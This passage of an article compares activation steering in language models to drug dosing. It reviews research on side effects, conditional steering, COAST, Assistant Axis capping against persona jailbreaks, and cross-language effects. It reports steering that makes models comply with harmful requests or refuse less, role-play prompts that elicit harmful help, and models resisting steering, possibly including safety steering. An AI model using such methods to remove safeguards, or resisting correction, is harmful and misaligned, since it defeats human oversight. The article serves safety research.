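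The simulation also measured only damage, which is the aim when killing bacteria but not when treating a patient. The best set of weak targets still included the node whose complete removal did the most damage, so the result supports acting on a central node more gently while also acting on other nodes, rather than avoiding it.

Splitting a steering dose across several features could reduce side effects for a different reason. Suppose three features at right angles to one another promote refusal equally well. Steering six units along one of them, or two along each, would have the same intended effect. But the collateral damage that Nguyen and colleagues defined grows with the square of the dose. The damage would be proportional to 6² = 36 for the single feature and 3 × 2² = 12 for the three together, if their overlaps with other features are similar and don't reinforce one another. That condition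 can fail, as when suppressing three Qwen features together corrupted recipes that suppressing any one of them had left intact.

### Small doses and large ones

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* gives a mathematical reason to expect small doses to be disproportionately safe. It analyses a simplified language model in which each concept is a set of words and the model has learned its training data perfectly. As the dose rises, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. The model's average prediction error on ordinary text, called the cross-entropy, rises near zero dose by

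increase in error ≈ ½ V α²

where V measures how unevenly the steering direction changes the odds of different words. No term is proportional to α itself, because training has already brought the error to its minimum, and the bottom of a valley is nearly flat.

Suppose V = 0.02 and the concept's probability rises by 0.05 per unit of dose. Doubling the dose α from 1 to 2 then doubles the gain from 0.05 to 0.10, but quadruples the added error from 0.01 to 0.04.

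At very large doses the error levels off, because normalisation leaves almost nothing of the original vector and the model's output no longer depends on the prompt. Tests on eleven real models, using a million tokens of web text, also showed that the error was lowest near a dose of zero and levelled off at large doses. The gain mostly followed an S-shaped curve, though in some cases the model began to favour punctuation over words related to the concept.

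The paper suggests that a developer first find the dose at which the output visibly degenerates, then search lower doses for the one that has the strongest effect while keeping the added error within a chosen limit.

Small doses raise the training error only slightly because it has a flat minimum at α = 0. A side effect such as agreeing with the user more often has no such minimum, so it could still grow in direct proportion to the dose. A small rise in prediction error is therefore weak evidence that other behaviours are unchanged.

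### Potency in chat and in agents

In pharmacology, potency is how small a dose produces half of a drug's maximum effect, and efficacy is how large that maximum is. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) applied this distinction to steering. Developers usually choose a dose in ordinary chat, but many models now work as agents that use tools over several steps. Pinto measured the effect of steering towards or away from refusal at several doses in both settings and fitted a curve for each setting.

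| Model and aim | Half-effect dose in chat | Half-effect dose as an agent | Agent dose as a share of chat dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, more refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% (not significant) |
| OLMo-2-7B, less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B, more refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% |

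In the last row, the dose that produces half the maximum effect on Qwen2.5-7B is 2.75 times as large in chat as in an agent. If the therapeutic index were below 2.75, a dose chosen in chat could be toxic in the agent. The one clear shift in the other direction, in Llama, was no longer statistically significant under a stricter rule for excluding high doses.

In Llama, the effect in the agent was 7 per cent of the effect in chat at one dose and 111 per cent at another, so comparing the two settings at a single dose would have been misleading.

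Pinto also recorded separately whether the text was still coherent. In one test on OLMo-2-7B, steering had almost its full effect on the agent at a dose of 30, but only 23 per cent of the outputs were coherent. At 43, about 1 per cent were. The fitted curve put the half-effect dose at 37, but Pinto excluded the test because the collapse in coherence made that figure meaningless. A curve for the intended effect can therefore look excellent at doses that make the output incoherent. Pinto's curves give the equivalent of ED50, but calculating a full therapeutic index would also require similar curves for other side effects.

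### Resistance midway through an answer

The effect of a constant dose can also change within a single answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them with unrelated features. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began an explanation of probability by describing people standing, sitting and lying down, because the steered feature concerned body positions. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started a much better explanation while the steering was still on.

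This kind of recovery happened in 3.8 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's steered answers and in fewer than 1 per cent of those from four smaller models. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 answers without steering. Recovery was most common at intermediate doses, because weak steering left little to correct and strong steering made the text too repetitive for recovery.

Much of the effect comes from the text itself. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy of the model the opening of an off-topic answer, it restarted more often than the steered model. About 95 per cent of its restarts led to a better answer, compared with about half of the steered model's.

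The researchers scored three kinds of steered continuation for relevance to find out what kept the model on topic after a restart. Continuations with no text before them averaged 8.7. Those that followed an ordinary on-topic passage, as long as the model's correction, averaged 30.4, and the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. On-topic text explains only about half of the improvement, and the cause of the rest is unknown. Ablating 26 features associated with self-correction cut restarts by a quarter, while ablating comparable random features did not reduce them.

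Resistance resembles drug tolerance, but it affects too few answers to provide much protection. The method counts only explicit restarts, so recoveries without one could be more common. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that a model might resist steering meant to make it safer. They deliberately chose features irrelevant to the prompts, so it is unclear whether the model would resist a refusal feature when someone asks for something dangerous.

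### Steering only when it is needed

A statin is safer partly because most of it goes to the liver. A model has no organs, but a developer can restrict steering to particular prompts, tokens or layers. Conditional steering applies the push only when a test on the model's activations is positive:

h' = h + αd if c · h > θ, and h' = h otherwise

Here c is a direction used to detect the situation, such as a dangerous request, and θ is a threshold. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 95 of these along with 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Conditional steering then affects 95 + 198 = 293 requests instead of all 10,000. It has no side effects on the other 9,707, however central the steered feature is.

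The protection depends on the test's accuracy. A disguised dangerous request may not trigger the test, and the 198 harmless requests still get the full steering dose.

### The least disruptive change

Nguyen and colleagues developed a method called COAST that keeps the intended change fixed and looks for the least harmful way to make it. It scales the activation h and the steering direction d to length one, then chooses a new activation x that solves

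minimise (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), subject to d · x = a and |x| = 1

The constraint d · x = a fixes how closely the new activation aligns with the steering direction. Within that constraint, COAST minimises the researchers' estimate of collateral damage, in which the matrix Σ gives more weight to movement along heavily used directions. Suppose two changes reach the same alignment. One moves the activation 0.3 units along a direction with a weight of 10, so the estimated damage is 10 × 0.3² = 0.9. The other moves it 0.5 units along a direction with a weight of 1, so the estimated damage is 1 × 0.5² = 0.25. COAST selects the second, although it is the larger change.

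The researchers steered four models to comply with harmful requests and tested the models' knowledge and reasoning on six short benchmarks. At the same rate of compliance, accuracy was up to 20 per cent higher with COAST than with plain addition. COAST slowed the models by only 1 to 4 per cent.

Most of this advantage seems to come from keeping the activation's length unchanged. Slerp, a simpler method, also keeps the length unchanged, but it rotates h directly towards d without using Σ. The table shows averages over the full range of steering strengths.

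| Model | Compliance, Slerp and COAST | Benchmark accuracy, Slerp and COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7%, 52.1% | 66.0%, 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7%, 54.8% | 60.1%, 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6%, 6.9% | 71.4%, 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3%, 19.5% | 71.9%, 72.2% |

COAST addresses off-target side effects, but it can do little about a feature that serves several functions, because every later part of the model that reads d still receives the change. If hubs are dangerous because many later features depend on them, the developer has to reduce the dose or restrict when it applies.

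### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of a broad target with a restricted dose. A chat model normally behaves as a helpful assistant, but it can drift into other characters, or personas. The researchers had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. A model's Assistant Axis is its average activation in its normal persona minus its average across the roles it fully played.

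This direction affects how the model describes itself, how it writes and how willing it is to cause harm. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the assistant end, the models invented human lives for themselves, and at high doses some wrote mystical prose. The researchers didn't count the direction's connections to later features, and it is not an SAE feature, so it is certainly a broad target but not necessarily a hub.

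Instead of pushing constantly towards the assistant, they set a minimum, a method they call activation capping:

h' = h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis and τ is the minimum. If τ = 5, capping raises an activation's component along v from 3 to 5 but leaves a component of 7 unchanged. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the values recorded across normal and role-playing answers. This is close to the average for normal answers, so the cap probably makes small corrections to many of those too.

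Capping was tested on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Without capping, between 65 and 89 per cent of such prompts worked, depending on the model. Capping eight of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B, or 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall.

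The researchers chose the layers and the minimum partly based on results from these same tests, so results on new tests may be a little worse. None of the four capability tests covers fiction or role-play, which the cap restricts most directly. Ong and colleagues found that steering a typical behaviour changed roughly 22 to 33 others, and four benchmarks could easily miss such changes.

Removing persona directions seems to do much more damage than capping. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Removing a group of persona directions from the activations during this training reduced broadly harmful behaviour from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. But the model completely failed to learn the narrow task. A related restriction on the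 weights greatly reduced its ability to portray a villainous author on request. The contrast with capping supports the idea that limiting a broad target can be safe even when removing it is harmful, but does not prove it, because these interventions were applied during training and capping is not.

The normal range also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) reports the axis in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. When the minimum was set from English data, the model's normal state was above it in English but below it in the other 30 languages. A cap meant to correct unusual behaviour would therefore alter ordinary answers in those languages, especially the ones with the least text on the web. A developer would need to set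 the minimum separately for each language, though Yoo and colleagues did not test how the English minimum affects the answers.

### Where the drug analogy fails

Only part of a drug's dose reaches its target. The gut absorbs some of it, the blood carries some to tissues that don't need it, and the liver turns some into other chemicals, which can be harmful. When steering a model, a developer sets the steering strength α exactly, at a chosen layer and token. Steering has no equivalent of the liver's chemical conversion, though later layers can still weaken or amplify the added vector's effect.

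Steering is also exactly reversible for new conversations, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Within a conversation, however, the text already written remains, and Liu's steered model usually kept writing in Chinese after the steering had stopped. Switching off the steering also doesn't undo actions an agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Testing is also much easier in a model than in patients. The statin trials needed more than 120,000 people, each of whom could be in only one treatment group at a time. A developer can run the same model on the same prompt with and without steering, at twenty doses, in an afternoon. A hub that would be too risky to try in a patient is therefore reasonable to try in a model before release, provided the tests cover the languages and agent tasks that users will use the model for.

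Cells evolved with constantly changing levels of their own proteins and have feedback that corrects many disturbances, as the liver does when a statin slows its cholesterol production. Ordinary training never exposes a model to steered activations, so it puts no comparable pressure on the model to develop such feedback, which makes models more fragile. The safe range for a central feature could therefore be narrower than the drug cases suggest, and only a dose-response test on that feature can measure it.
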